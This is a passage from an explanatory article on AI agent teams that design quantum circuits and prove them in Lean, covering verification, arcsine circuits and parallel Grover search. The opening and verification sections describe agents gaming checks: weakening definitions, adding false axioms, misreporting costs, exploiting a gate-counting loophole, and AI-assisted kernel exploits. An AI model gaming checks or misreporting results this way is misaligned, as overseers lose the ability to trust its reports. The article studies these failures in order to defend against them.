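- **Changing a helper definition.** If the function that counts T gates always returned 0, the cost theorem would look the same but mean nothing.
- **Adding an axiom.** Lean accepts axioms without proof, and an axiom stating something false makes every theorem provable.
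- **Turning off the kernel.** Lean has a debugging option that skips the kernel's check.
- **Misreporting the cost.** An agent could prove one figure and report a lower one.

An agent could do some of these things without intending to deceive. If it tries many edits and keeps those that stop the error messages, it may end up with a weaker theorem. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs and puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

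Even compiling an untrusted file is risky. Lean proofs use tactics, small programs that construct the proof, and these can do anything on the computer that other programs can. A malicious file could alter the specification before anyone checked the file against it.

### The external check

An external verifier therefore runs each submission again in a clean sandbox, an isolated environment that the agents cannot reach. It uses the Comparator, which Lean's developers first built for competitions in which AI systems prove theorems. The Comparator takes a trusted file with the original problem and an untrusted file with the proposed solution, and it works in five steps:

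1. It compiles the original problem in a sandbox where programs can read files but can write almost nowhere. It then exports the definitions and proofs as plain data.
2. It does the same with the solution.
3. It compares every definition that the target theorems' statements use in the two exports.
4. It finds the axioms behind the solution's proofs and rejects any that are not on the permitted list.
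5. It passes the exported solution to the kernel, which checks every proof again.

The Comparator avoids Lean's compiled files because Lean loads them straight into memory, so a doctored file could attack the program that reads it.

A submission to the Google project had to meet three conditions. One was that the target theorems, and every definition they depend on directly or indirectly, match the specification. For example, the cost theorem uses a cost function, which uses a gate counter, so the Comparator would detect a change to the counter.

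The proofs also had to use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The axiom `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection known not to be empty. Ordinary mathematics relies on all three. Lean treats `sorry`, which marks an unfinished proof, as an extra axiom, so this condition catches a `sorry` even in a supporting lemma. It also rules out proofs that accept the result of running compiled code, because those depend on an extra axiom that the compiler is correct.

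Last, the proved cost had to reduce to the explicit figure or formula that the team claimed. This was necessary because the Comparator checks the name and type of each definition used to fill a gap, but leaves the content to the solver. According to Lean's documentation, such gaps are easy to exploit. Suppose a challenge asks for a statement equivalent to some conjecture, and the expected answer is "true" or "false". A solver could enter the conjecture itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Similarly, a team could define its claimed cost as "whatever this circuit costs" and prove the cost theorem without giving a number.

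The documentation therefore advises that a person or another program always check what fills the gaps. Requiring an explicit cost provides this check for the cost gap. The correctness theorem provides it for the circuit, so the theorem must be strict enough to rule out useless answers. For example, a weaker version of the enzyme specification would have accepted an empty circuit.

### Two kinds of failure

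Some of the agents' candidates had broken proofs that bypassed Lean's checks in the workspace, and others relied on inaccurate resource estimates from scripts. The external verifier rejected the broken proofs, and agents on other teams criticized doubtful estimates, so researchers did not have to read the code to find these errors.

Loopholes in the specifications needed human attention. When agents exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, their submissions could still meet all three conditions because the flaw was in the specification. Shirobokov and colleagues do not describe the exact trick. As a hypothetical example, if a specification counted T gates but not Toffoli gates, an agent could replace groups of T gates with Toffolis and report a large saving. The machine would still have to prepare magic states for the Toffolis, so the circuit would take no fewer resources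 to run.

When researchers revise a specification to close a loophole, earlier proofs no longer match it, so existing circuits have to pass the check again.

### How teams reused one another's work

The external check made it safe for a team to build on another team's circuit without reviewing its code. The shared wiki was a version-controlled repository with a directory for each problem, containing the best verified solution, partial Lean files with useful lemmas, and notes summarizing ideas. Software checked the solutions and partial files, but the notes were only reviewed. They labeled each idea as verified, promising or a dead end.

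By default, a new solution had to cut the cost by at least 5% to enter the wiki, so that teams didn't have to keep adapting to tiny improvements. For problems with established solutions, a smaller reduction also qualified if the Lean code became at least 20% shorter. Code length mattered because the files grew with each round of improvements, and long files take longer to compile and use up more of the limited text an agent can process at once.

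In the fusion problem, one team proved that a proposed shortcut could not work, and other teams dropped two similar proposals because of its note. One team also proved supporting lemmas that a second team imported and a third used in its own fusion circuit.

Every four hours the agents held a forum session, which the researchers called a conference. The agents criticized one another's claims, asked questions, and suggested designs for other teams to try. The rules encouraged direct replies because agents on unstructured message boards tend to post status reports that nobody answers. A claim made at a conference did not count until a team had proved it and published the result to the wiki.

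Seven teams worked on the photochemistry circuit, and the lead changed eight times after Team 1's initial run. The largest single improvement reduced the circuit's resource use by 34%. Team 1 proposed the idea at a conference, and Team 2 refined it and proved that it worked. The final circuit combines techniques from three teams.

In the fusion problem, Teams 2 and 3 took turns shrinking a shared ancilla register. Over five wiki records, and with criticism from Team 1, they cut it from 288 qubits to 231. It fell to 210 in later records.

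Shirobokov and colleagues classified each verified improvement made once both the wiki and the conferences were active by where its new idea came from. On average across the three scientific simulations, 61% of the cost reduction came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from other teams' wiki entries or Lean files. They measured the reduction on a logarithmic scale, so halving the cost counts equally at any stage of the search.

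The average combines very different results. Ideas from other teams account for 13% of the reduction in the fusion problem and 63% in the enzyme problem. The classification is approximate because a single proof often combines ideas from several places. The percentages also don't measure how much the exchange helped, since a team working alone might have found some of the same ideas later. Measuring that would require a comparison with isolated teams that had the same computing budget.

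### Errors in Lean's kernel

These checks depend on the kernel rejecting invalid proofs. In the summer of 2026, researchers found several soundness bugs in the kernel. Such bugs allow a proof of `False`, from which any theorem can be derived.

Patrick Hulin found one of the bugs with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. According to that version's release notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attack needed hostile code running in the same process as the kernel. The bug didn't affect proofs checked with the Comparator.

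Because of another bug, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the disproof on 25 July. It was written with AI assistance and contained no `sorry`. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian posted extracts from the developers' account that explain what happened.

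Lean lets users define data types with parameters, including parameters that none of the type's contents use. When one type was nested inside another, the kernel built an auxiliary type that omitted these unused parameters. It never checked what the user had supplied for them, so it could accept a meaningless expression. The mistake was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour later.

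The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that an attacker could exploit this bug even through the Comparator. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did inspect the parameters, but it had an unrelated bug in another check, and the disproof exploited both bugs. The up-to-date version would have rejected it.

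The developers then searched for related problems. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists another soundness bug that affected Comparator users, along with several that did not. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more routes to `False`, which the developers fixed in August:

- **A faulty memory of past comparisons.** The kernel stored pairs of expressions that it had found equal and combined them into groups. Its equality test can miss some true equalities, so grouping made its answers depend on the order of earlier questions. An OpenAI agent built two working exploits from this, and nanoda rejects both.
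- **A wrong answer in an unclear case.** When the kernel could not tell whether an expression was a proposition, it treated it as not being one. This let an attacker extract data that Lean's rules protect. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too.
- **A counter that overflowed.** Lean counts how many parts of a program use each object in memory. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the count wrap around and corrupt the object. Checkers that don't run on Lean's own software were unaffected.

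The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), dated 21 August, describes these fixes and a new check on some of the rules that the kernel generates. The release also requires a newer version of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic with large numbers, because errors in older versions could cause wrong results in Lean.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) points out that Selsam's three attacks need a deliberately constructed input. Ordinary mistakes in a circuit proof would be very unlikely to trigger them. But the Collatz episode shows that AI systems can help construct such inputs, so a second checker is worthwhile. The Comparator can optionally run nanoda as well as the official kernel. A false proof then passes only if both programs accept it, as the versions available at the time did with the Collatz disproof.

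There are now many other checkers. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, listed about three dozen entries, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, C# and COBOL. The site runs them on 97 invalid proofs and about 150 valid ones. The official kernel, version 4.35.0, rejected all the invalid proofs and accepted all the valid ones, as did ten other entries, although some of these are different builds of the same program.

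A perfect score shows only that a checker handles the known cases, and not every checker is independent of the official kernel. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean derives directly from that kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. For example, it had the bug behind the Collatz disproof.

Rechecking Google's published proofs with a newer kernel or a different checker should take little computing time. In the Arena's measurements, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, and nanoda takes 16. If someone finds another kernel bug, researchers can fix it and recheck the proofs without redesigning the circuits.

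### What still has to be trusted

A reader who accepts one of the verified circuits doesn't have to trust the agents, their prompts or the text of their proofs. The remaining assumptions are:

- Lean's logic and its three standard axioms are consistent.
- The kernel applies the logic correctly, or at least one kernel does if several have checked the proof.
- The Comparator, its sandbox and the computer underneath them work properly.
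- The library correctly defines quantum states, programs, gates and costs.
- The specification describes the problem that the researchers meant to solve.

The kernel and the Comparator serve all Lean users, so many people have a reason to look for faults in them. Far fewer people use the quantum library and the specifications. A proof also cannot show that a Hamiltonian in a specification has the right physical constants.

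A common objection to formal verification is that a proof only moves the risk from the program to the specification. For example, kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a data compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is about compressing data and then decompressing it. Such a theorem covers files that the program itself compressed, but not a damaged or hostile file from somewhere else, which is what an attacker would send.

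Shirobokov and colleagues reply that the specification is much easier to review. Researchers check the physical model and the cost rules once, before the run, and the verifier applies them to every circuit the teams submit. Without formal proofs, a person would have to review each new circuit and its error analysis, and check again whenever one team borrowed another's work. In the photochemistry problem, the lead changed eight times, and the solutions became long enough to strain the agents' limits on text length.

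The reply is convincing about the amount of work, but a mistake in a specification does more damage than a mistake in one circuit because it affects every proof based on that specification. A search for the circuit that uses the fewest resources is also likely to find the mistake, since exploiting a loophole can be easier than improving a circuit. The Toffoli incident is an example. Researchers therefore have to read a specification as an adversary would, looking for the circuit that satisfies it with the fewest resources, and be ready to revise the specification when the agents find an unexpected answer.

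## The arcsine circuit: tested first, then proved

The arcsine circuit is far smaller than the three scientific simulations. For most of the search, ordinary software could test candidates at full size, which it could not do for the other four problems. The arcsine problem therefore allows a direct comparison between testing and proof.

### What the circuit is for

Many quantum algorithms compute a number in a register and then convert it into an amplitude. A rotation gate with angle θ does this by turning a fresh qubit from |0⟩ into cos θ|0⟩ + sin θ|1⟩. If the number is y = 0.6, the angle has to be arcsin(0.6) ≈ 0.644, which gives 0.8|0⟩ + 0.6|1⟩. When the register is in a superposition, each branch has its own y and needs its own angle, so the quantum computer has to calculate the arcsine itself. Each bit of the angle then switches a fixed rotation on or off.

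*Optimizing Quantum Circuits for Arithmetic* (Häner, Roetteler and Svore, 2018) gives the example of a method for solving systems of linear equations, which has to turn a computed value 1/x into an amplitude. Algorithms that load probability distributions need the same conversion. According to Shirobokov and colleagues, the arcsine often accounts for most of the resource-intensive gates in such routines.

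### What the circuit must do

The specification requires this action:

|y⟩|b⟩|0…0⟩ → |y⟩|b + z(y)⟩|0…0⟩

Here y is the input, b is the value already in the output register, and z(y) is the circuit's approximation to arcsin(y). Both registers have 25 bits: one for the sign, one for the whole part and 23 for the fraction. They hold numbers from −2 to just under 2 in steps of 2⁻²³, or about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. Sums too large for this range wrap around.

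For each of the 2²⁴ + 1 = 16,777,217 inputs y from −1 to 1, z(y) must be within 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ of the true arcsine. The permitted error is slightly more than one step, so at least two register values are acceptable for each input, and a designer can choose whichever takes the fewest gates.

The required action covers all 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations of y and b. Nearly half the possible values of y lie outside the range from −1 to 1, so they have no arcsine. For those values, the accuracy limit doesn't apply, but the circuit must still leave y unchanged and return its ancillas to zero.

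Adding to b keeps the operation reversible and lets an algorithm erase the angle after using it. Flipping every bit of b before and after the circuit turns the addition into a subtraction, with no extra T gates. An algorithm that erases the angle this way runs the arcsine circuit twice for each conversion. The specification covers one run and leaves out the rotation.

### Why kickmix circuits are easy to test

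*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) introduced kickmix, the restricted family with which the agents began, for circuits that break cryptography. Other groups have since used it to check AI-designed circuits. Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, describe the permitted operations, which are mainly:

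- reversible logic gates, such as the controlled-NOT and the Toffoli, which turn one string of 0s and 1s into another;
- phase gates, such as Z and CZ, which leave the string alone and change its phase (Z flips the sign when its qubit is 1, and CZ when both its qubits are 1);
- measurements that erase a temporary value, followed by phase gates that repair the sign.

If the input is a single string, the state after each of these operations is also a single string with a phase, not a superposition of several. A simulator therefore stores one bit per qubit plus the phase, which for a 100-qubit circuit means about 100 bits instead of 2¹⁰⁰ amplitudes. Its running time is proportional to the number of gates. Khattar and colleagues' simulator carries out 60 billion operations a second on one processor core.

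The erasing step saves many T gates. Computing the AND of two bits into an ancilla takes four T gates, but erasing it takes none. To erase it, the circuit applies a Hadamard gate to the ancilla, measures it and resets it to 0. If the random measurement result is 0, nothing more is needed. If it is 1, the branches in which both bits are 1 have picked up a minus sign, which a CZ gate on the two bits removes.

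The simulator also chooses these measurement results at random. If a circuit leaves out the repair, the sign is wrong in half the runs in which the ancilla held a 1, so repeated tests expose the mistake.

### From 108 million to 369,800

The table shows how the spacetime cost fell. The baseline is the circuit by Häner and colleagues.

| Stage | How it was checked | Qubits | T gates | Q·T | Total reduction |
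|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from 2018 | simulation at 2,000 points | 245 | 440,576 | 1.08 × 10⁸ | – |
| Kickmix search | tests | 102 | 4,884 | 498,168 | 217× |
| Further search, still within kickmix | Lean | 100 | 4,152 | 415,200 | 260× |
| Search beyond kickmix | Lean | 100 | 3,698 | 369,800 | 292× |

Kickmix tests needed no proof, so the agents could try many designs. They then used their best tested circuit as the starting point in Lean. At first they improved it with gates that kickmix allows, then they moved to gates that it does not.

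Shirobokov and colleagues give two accounts of the middle step. In the main text, they credit the kickmix search with the whole reduction to 415,200. In the appendix, which the table follows, they write that the kickmix search stopped at 498,168 and that the agents reached 415,200 after moving to Lean. The reduction achieved with tests alone was therefore 260× according to the main text, or 217× according to the appendix.

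The last step is the same in both accounts. Circuits that kickmix can express account for a reduction by a factor of about 260, and going beyond kickmix gave a further 11% reduction. On a logarithmic scale, that last step is about 2% of the total.

### How the circuit works

The arcsine is hard to approximate with a single polynomial because its slope, 1/√(1 − y²), grows without limit as y approaches 1. The 2018 design avoids the steep part of the curve with a formula that needs a square root. The agents' circuit instead divides the range from 0 to 1 into 440 intervals, which get narrower as the curve gets steeper. It uses a different quadratic polynomial on each, so it needs no square root.

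1. **Remove the sign.** Since arcsin(−y) = −arcsin(y), the circuit works with |y| and flips the sign of the result for negative inputs.
2. **Separate the linear part.** The circuit treats the arcsine as |y| plus a remainder and approximates only the remainder. At |y| = 0.5, the remainder is about 0.024.
3. **Find the interval.** The circuit counts the leading zeros of 1 − |y|, the distance from 1. For |y| = 0.9, the distance is 0.1, or 0.00011… in binary, and the three zeros after the point place it between 1/16 and 1/8. Controlled swaps then shift the bits left. This gives a 9-bit interval number s and a position t within the interval.
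4. **Look up the coefficients.** The circuit computes the three coefficients A, B and C that belong to interval s.
5. **Evaluate the polynomial.** It adds A + Bt + Ct² to b.
6. **Clean up.** Measurements and phase gates erase the coefficients and other temporary values without using T gates. The circuit then reverses the shift and restores the sign of y.

The circuit handles |y| = 1 separately.

The registers for y and b take up 50 qubits, so the calculation has to fit into the other 50, the ancillas. The circuit reuses them. For example, it adds the 19 high bits of A to b and erases them before it computes the remaining coefficient bits in the same qubits. At peak use, the ancillas hold 19 bits of A, 24 bits of B and C, 5 work bits for the lookup, 1 bit of the interval number and 1 bit moved from |y|. Six of the interval number's nine bits need no ancillas because they are the top bits of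 t.

### The block that kickmix cannot express

The final improvement is in the coefficient lookup. Each coefficient bit is a fixed function of the nine bits of s. Any such function is an XOR of products of those bits, such as s₁s₄ ⊕ s₂s₃s₇ ⊕ s₅, where ⊕ is XOR and gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The kickmix circuit computes some products that several coefficient bits share, then adds the products for each bit one at a time, using an AND with four T gates for each product.

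Beyond kickmix, the agents found a block that computes u₁v₁ ⊕ u₂v₂ ⊕ … ⊕ uᵣvᵣ all at once. It uses 2r + 2 T gates, while r separate ANDs would use 4r. For two products, that is 6 instead of 8. The block has three steps:

1. A Hadamard gate puts the coefficient qubit into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2.
2. T gates and their inverses, written T†, change the relative phase of the two branches. The branches keep the same sign if the XOR is 0 and get opposite signs if it is 1.
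3. A second Hadamard gate turns (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 into |0⟩ and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 into |1⟩, so the qubit ends up holding the XOR.

One way to carry out step 2 shows why six T gates are enough. A T gate rotates the phase by an eighth of a turn when its qubit is 1, and T† rotates it the other way. Let w be the coefficient qubit's value in a branch. For a single product uv, the circuit applies T to w, T† to w ⊕ u, T† to w ⊕ v and T to w ⊕ u ⊕ v. It computes these XORs with controlled-NOT gates, which use no T gates.

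When u and v are both 1, the four gates rotate the w = 0 branch back a quarter turn and the w = 1 branch forward a quarter turn. The branches are then half a turn apart, so they have opposite signs. In every other case, the rotations within each branch cancel.

For the second product, the circuit swaps every T with a T†. The second product's T† on w cancels the first product's T on w, leaving three gates for each product, six in total. If both products are 1, the two half-turns also cancel, as an XOR requires.

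The block leaves an unwanted sign that depends on s. Z and CZ gates cancel these signs over each lookup pass, again without T gates. The saving grows with the number of products, and the largest blocks in the circuit combine seven products with 16 T gates instead of 28.

A kickmix simulator cannot simulate this block because it tracks only one string. The first Hadamard gate creates two branches, and the result depends on how they interfere.

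The stated total of 3,698 T gates is consistent with this design. The final circuit has 41 of these blocks, which use 364 T gates before the addition of A and 230 after it, or 594 altogether. By the 2r + 2 formula, the blocks combine 256 products, which would take 1,024 T gates with separate ANDs. The rest of the circuit contains 776 ANDs with four T gates each, which add the other 3,104.

The blocks also need no extra work qubits, because they write directly into the coefficient qubits. The circuit can therefore leave more bits of B and C until after it has added A, which frees qubits for the adder. Together, these changes reduce the lookup-and-add stage from 1,348 to 894 T gates.

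### How much of the 290× is real

Lean checked the new circuit's resource count but not the baseline, which the researchers calculated from formulas in the 2018 paper. The ratio between the two is therefore not formally proved.

Häner and colleagues use a polynomial when |y| is less than 0.5. For larger values they use the identity

arcsin(y) = π/2 − 2 arcsin(√((1 − y)/2)),

and find the square root by Newton's method, which improves a first guess in repeated steps. The baseline is their version with 35-bit numbers, three Newton steps and a degree-3 polynomial. Shirobokov and colleagues count 34,608 Toffoli gates for the polynomial and 75,536 for the square root. At four T gates each, that makes 440,576 T gates, which they multiply by 245 qubits. They leave out the steps that choose between the two methods and combine the results, so they call the figure a lower bound.

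However, the 2018 paper's formula for the complete arcsine gives 91,240 Toffolis at these settings, less than the 110,144 in the supposed lower bound. The difference comes from the polynomial. According to the 2018 formulas, one multiply-and-add step takes 2,163 Toffolis, and a degree-3 polynomial needs three steps, or 6,489 Toffolis. The researchers' figure for one evaluation is 17,304 Toffolis, exactly enough for eight steps.

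Using 91,240 Toffolis and the same 245 qubits would lower the reduction to about 242×. But the new specification requires erasing the square root and the polynomial's result, and the 2018 procedure includes neither step. Erasing them could nearly double the number of gates.

The baseline is also less accurate than the new circuit. Häner and colleagues plotted another version with 50-bit numbers and four Newton steps, which would take 220,411 Toffolis and 400 qubits by their formulas. The reduction relative to that version would be about 950×.

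These adjustments apply to a 2018 design, and newer components were available. Shirobokov and colleagues note that a recent inverse-square-root circuit by Khattar and colleagues takes only 7,735 Toffolis. They estimate that using it could make the baseline up to 3× more efficient, which would lower the improvement over the baseline to about 97×.

Heavey (2025) had also already redesigned the whole arcsine circuit in *Optimised T counts and active volume estimates*, replacing the adders and the square root. This cut the leading term in the T count almost sixfold but needed more qubits. For 36-bit numbers with two bits before the binary point, a degree-6 polynomial and four T gates per Toffoli, Heavey's formulas give 77,140 T gates and 398 qubits. The spacetime cost is about 3.1 × 10⁷, or 83 times that of the new circuit. This comparison is rough because Heavey gives no error for the arcsine.

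| Baseline | Q·T | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 circuit, researchers' count | 1.08 × 10⁸ | 292× |
| 2018 circuit, its own formula | 8.9 × 10⁷ | 242× |
| 2018 circuit, 50 bits and four Newton steps | 3.5 × 10⁸ | 954× |
| 2018 circuit with the newer square root | as low as 3.6 × 10⁷ | as low as 97× |
| 2025 redesign | 3.1 × 10⁷ | 83× |

The 290× figure is reasonable as a comparison with the 2018 circuit, but something near 100× is a more realistic measure of how far the agents improved on the designs available in 2026. The choice of baseline does not affect the 11% saved by going beyond kickmix.

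### What the proof adds to testing

If a kickmix circuit for the arcsine has 10,000 operations in total, a single core running 60 billion operations a second could try every value of y, with one value of b for each, in about six seconds. Trying all 2⁵⁰ combinations of y and b would take about six years, or two days on a thousand cores. Such an exhaustive test is feasible for one finished circuit, though not for every candidate in a search.

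Even a test of every combination would try each one with only one random set of measurement results. If the circuit left out a sign repair that mattered for just one combination, the test would miss the mistake half the time. A tester could save time by arguing that the adder works the same way for every b, but that argument would be a small proof.

Random testing gives a weaker guarantee. Khattar and colleagues calculate that a circuit that passes 102,400 random tests almost certainly fails on fewer than 0.1% of inputs. Under some conditions, this result extends to superpositions, and the probabilities of any later measurement would be wrong by at most about 6 percentage points. The tester has to draw the inputs with the same probabilities as the algorithm that will use the circuit, which is a problem for a general-purpose subroutine such as the arcsine.

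Random tests can also miss special cases. A mistake in how the circuit handles |y| = 1 would affect only two of the 16,777,217 inputs in the range. If a tester drew 102,400 of these inputs at random, the chance of drawing either one would be about 1.2%. The intervals closest to 1 also contain very few inputs, so random tests could miss an error in their coefficients. The Lean proof covers every input, every value of b and every measurement result.

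Shirobokov and colleagues describe the final circuit as hard to verify outside Lean. A kickmix simulator can't test it, but a sparse simulator, which stores only the nonzero amplitudes, probably could. Each new block starts and ends with a single string, so if the blocks run one after another, there are never more than two branches to store. Lean was therefore probably not essential for checking this design. It helped mainly during the search, because the agents could try any gates without first needing a simulator that could handle them.

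## Parallel Grover search: a proof about lists of every large size

The arcsine circuit has one fixed size, so a tester could try all its inputs. The search results concern infinite families of programs, with one program for each list length. Testing cannot settle these results because they bound the number of queries as the list grows.

### Grover's search

A search problem has N items, of which k are marked. The only way to tell whether an item is marked is to query an oracle, a subroutine that returns yes or no. An ordinary computer looking for a single marked item needs about N/2 queries on average. The quantum algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996 needs about (π/4)√N.

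The oracle acts on an item number x and an answer qubit b:

|b⟩|x⟩ → |b ⊕ f(x)⟩|x⟩,

where f(x) is 1 if x is marked and 0 otherwise. If the answer qubit starts in |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, flipping it only multiplies the state by −1. A query then reverses the sign of the marked items' amplitudes and changes nothing else.

Each step of Grover's algorithm is a query followed by a fixed operation called diffusion, which replaces every amplitude a by 2ā − a, where ā is the average amplitude. With four items, one of them marked, every amplitude starts at ½. The query changes the marked amplitude to −½, which lowers the average to ¼. Diffusion then gives the marked item an amplitude of 1 and the others 0, so one query finds it with certainty.

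Longer lists take more steps. The state always lies in a plane, so one can picture it as an arrow at an angle φ, where sin²φ is the chance that a measurement gives a marked item. The arrow starts at a small angle θ, where sin²θ = k/N, and each step turns it by 2θ. After about (π/4)√(N/k) steps, the arrow is close to a right angle and a measurement is nearly certain to give a marked item.

Further steps turn the arrow past the right angle and lower the chance of success. *Tight bounds on quantum searching* (Boyer, Brassard and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of a list of 2²⁰ items, about a million. With one marked item, 804 steps make success almost certain. With four, the arrow turns twice as fast, and the chance of success after 804 steps is less than one in a million. The DeepMind specification avoids this problem by giving the program the value of k.

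### Several queries at once

A machine with m copies of the oracle can make m queries in the same round. *Optimal parallel quantum query algorithms* (Jeffery, Magniez and de Wolf, 2013) explains that this is useful in practice because qubits lose their state over time, and a computation that finishes in fewer rounds leaves less time for errors.

Zalka (1999) proved in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* that when one item is marked, m parallel queries can reduce the number of rounds by at most a factor of √m. Splitting the list into m blocks and searching them separately achieves this. With 1,024 queries per round, a search takes 1/32 as many rounds but makes 32 times as many queries in total.

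Shirobokov and colleagues set one task of finding any one of the k marked items and another of finding all of them. The program must stop with probability 1 and always give a correct answer, so it can't save queries by accepting some errors. Both m and k range over the eleven powers of two from 1 to 1,024, giving 121 settings for each task. The cost is the expected number of rounds, computed with the library's rules for expected cost over loops.

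### What the theorems state

For each task and setting, Lean certifies a rational number R for which

D ≤ R · D_std for all sufficiently large n, where N = 2ⁿ.

Here D is the expected number of rounds, averaged over every choice of the k marked items. This average equals the worst case because a program can randomly shuffle the item numbers without making a query.

D_std is a fixed scale. For finding one item it is (π/4)√(N/(mk)), and for finding all of them it is

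(π/4)√(N/m) · (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√k),

which is the sum of the scales for finding the items one after another. It is not a lower limit, and it cancels when one compares two methods.

The phrase "for all sufficiently large n" means that the bound holds at every length beyond some point. A test checks only one list length, leaving infinitely many unchecked. Results on small lists can also be misleading. The four-item search above takes one query, or 0.64 of the scale, which is better than any figure below for long lists with one marked item and one query per round. Conversely, a program could do badly at every length a computer can simulate and still satisfy the theorem.

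The theorem holds for long enough lists but gives no minimum length, so it guarantees nothing about any particular list. It counts only rounds of queries, so the operations between them can be arbitrarily complicated and the workspace can be any size. Counting only these rounds is reasonable when the oracle takes most of the running time. Zalka expected the other steps to be much easier than the oracle in any sensible use of Grover's algorithm, but some of the agents' programs do far more between queries than Grover's does.

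### One query at a time: 0.879 and 0.818

Running Grover's algorithm to the right angle counts as 1 on this scale. The last queries raise the chance of success very little, so Boyer and colleagues stop early, measure, and start again if the result is wrong.

Stopping at angle φ takes (φ/2)√(N/k) queries per attempt, and the program needs 1/sin²φ attempts on average. The ratio of the expected total to the scale is therefore 2φ/(π sin²φ). This ratio is lowest when tan φ = 2φ, at about 67°, where it is 0.879 and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.845. In the example with 2²⁰ items, the average falls from 804 steps to 706.

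A restart discards the program's progress. *Weakly Measured Loops for Quantum Amplitude Amplification* (Fang and Heunen, 2026) avoids this with weak measurements, which reveal a little about the state and disturb it only slightly. In the DeepMind version, the answer qubit starts close to |−⟩, and the program measures it after the query. The same query therefore reverses the marked items' signs and gives a small chance of detecting one.

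The program first turns the arrow to 45°, where the chance of success rises fastest. This takes half the usual number of steps. It then alternates checks with diffusion:

1. A check of strength κ detects a marked item with probability κ/2 and leaves the register holding one.
2. If it detects nothing, the marked amplitude shrinks by a factor of √(1 − κ), which turns the arrow back by about κ/4.
3. The sign reversal and the diffusion turn the arrow forward by 2θ. With κ = 8θ, it returns to 45°.

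Each check therefore succeeds with probability 4θ, and the expected number of checks is 1/(4θ), or about ¼√(N/k). Dividing by (π/4)√(N/k) gives 1/π, so the total relative query count is 1/2 + 1/π ≈ 0.818. For the list of 2²⁰ items, that is about 658 queries.

Fang and Heunen prove that this is the best constant for methods that return to the same angle after every failed check. A different kind of method might do better. Zalka's proof that Grover's algorithm is optimal concerns the best chance of success after a fixed number of queries, so it doesn't rule out a lower average. But it does imply that the chance of having finished after T queries can't exceed approximately sin²(2θT). Adding up the chances of not having finished then gives an average of at least half the scale, so the constant for one marked item, currently 0.818, can't fall below 0.5.

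Since 1/2 + 1/π is irrational, a certified R for this method has to be slightly larger, which leaves room for rounding on finite lists. By Fang and Heunen's formulas, the method takes at most about one query more than 0.8183 times the scale, so R = 0.819 would hold for lists of roughly four million items or more. The minimum list size could be much higher for large m and k.

### Finding one item with many queries

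When only one item is marked, weak checks work inside each of Zalka's m blocks. The checks never detect anything in the empty blocks, and the relative cost is again 0.818. The researchers included this combination in the baseline, and the agents' programs only match it, as they do when m = 1. Together these two cases cover 21 of the 121 settings.

With several marked items, splitting the list causes trouble because nobody knows how many fall in each block. A block with four marked items turns twice as fast as a block with one, so no single schedule suits them all. Gingrich, Williams and Cerf, in *Generalized Quantum Search with Parallelism*, let m registers search the whole list independently instead. All the registers stop at angle φ, and the attempt fails only if every one of them misses, which has probability cos²ᵐφ. Relative to the scale, the expected cost is

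2√m φ / (π(1 − cos²ᵐφ)).

The best stopping angle shrinks as m grows. For m = 2, it is about 46° and the relative cost is 0.942. For m = 1,024, it is 2° and the relative cost is 0.997. At that angle, each register succeeds about once in 800 attempts, but at least one succeeds about 72% of the time. These figures don't depend on k and are the baseline for the other 100 settings.

The agents' programs join the registers and treat the m item numbers as a single entry in the list of all possible m-tuples. With every answer qubit in |−⟩, each marked item in the tuple contributes a factor of −1, so the round reverses the sign of exactly the tuples with an odd number of marked items. When N is large, these are about mk/N of all tuples, and nearly all of them contain just one marked item. The problem is now an ordinary search in which the marked fraction is mk/N instead of k/N. Weak checks that test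 the whole tuple solve it at a relative cost of 0.818 in all 100 settings.

The improvement is 0.942/0.818 = 1.15× for two queries per round and 0.997/0.818 = 1.22× for 1,024.

Part of this gain doesn't require joining the registers. Suppose each register searches independently but uses weak checks, holding its arrow at angle α. Each check then succeeds with probability 4θ tan α, and the expected number of rounds is

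α/(2θ) + 1/(4mθ tan α).

This is lowest when sin²α = 1/(2m). For m = 1,024, this combination of two published ideas, which the researchers did not include among their baselines, has a relative cost of 0.900. The 1.22× is therefore the product of about 1.11× from adding weak checks and 1.10× from joining the registers.

### Finding every item

Once a program has found a marked item, it can cancel the oracle's mark on that item without a query, because the item is now known, and then search for the next one. Repeating the new find-one program k times finds all the items with a relative query count of 0.818, so a lower figure requires finding several items at once.

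Grover and Radhakrishnan, in *Quantum search for multiple items using parallel queries*, divide the list at random into m blocks and search them in parallel. They search each block assuming that it holds t marked items, then t − 1, and so on down to 1. When the assumed number equals the true number, the search finds a marked item with certainty, and both numbers drop by one.

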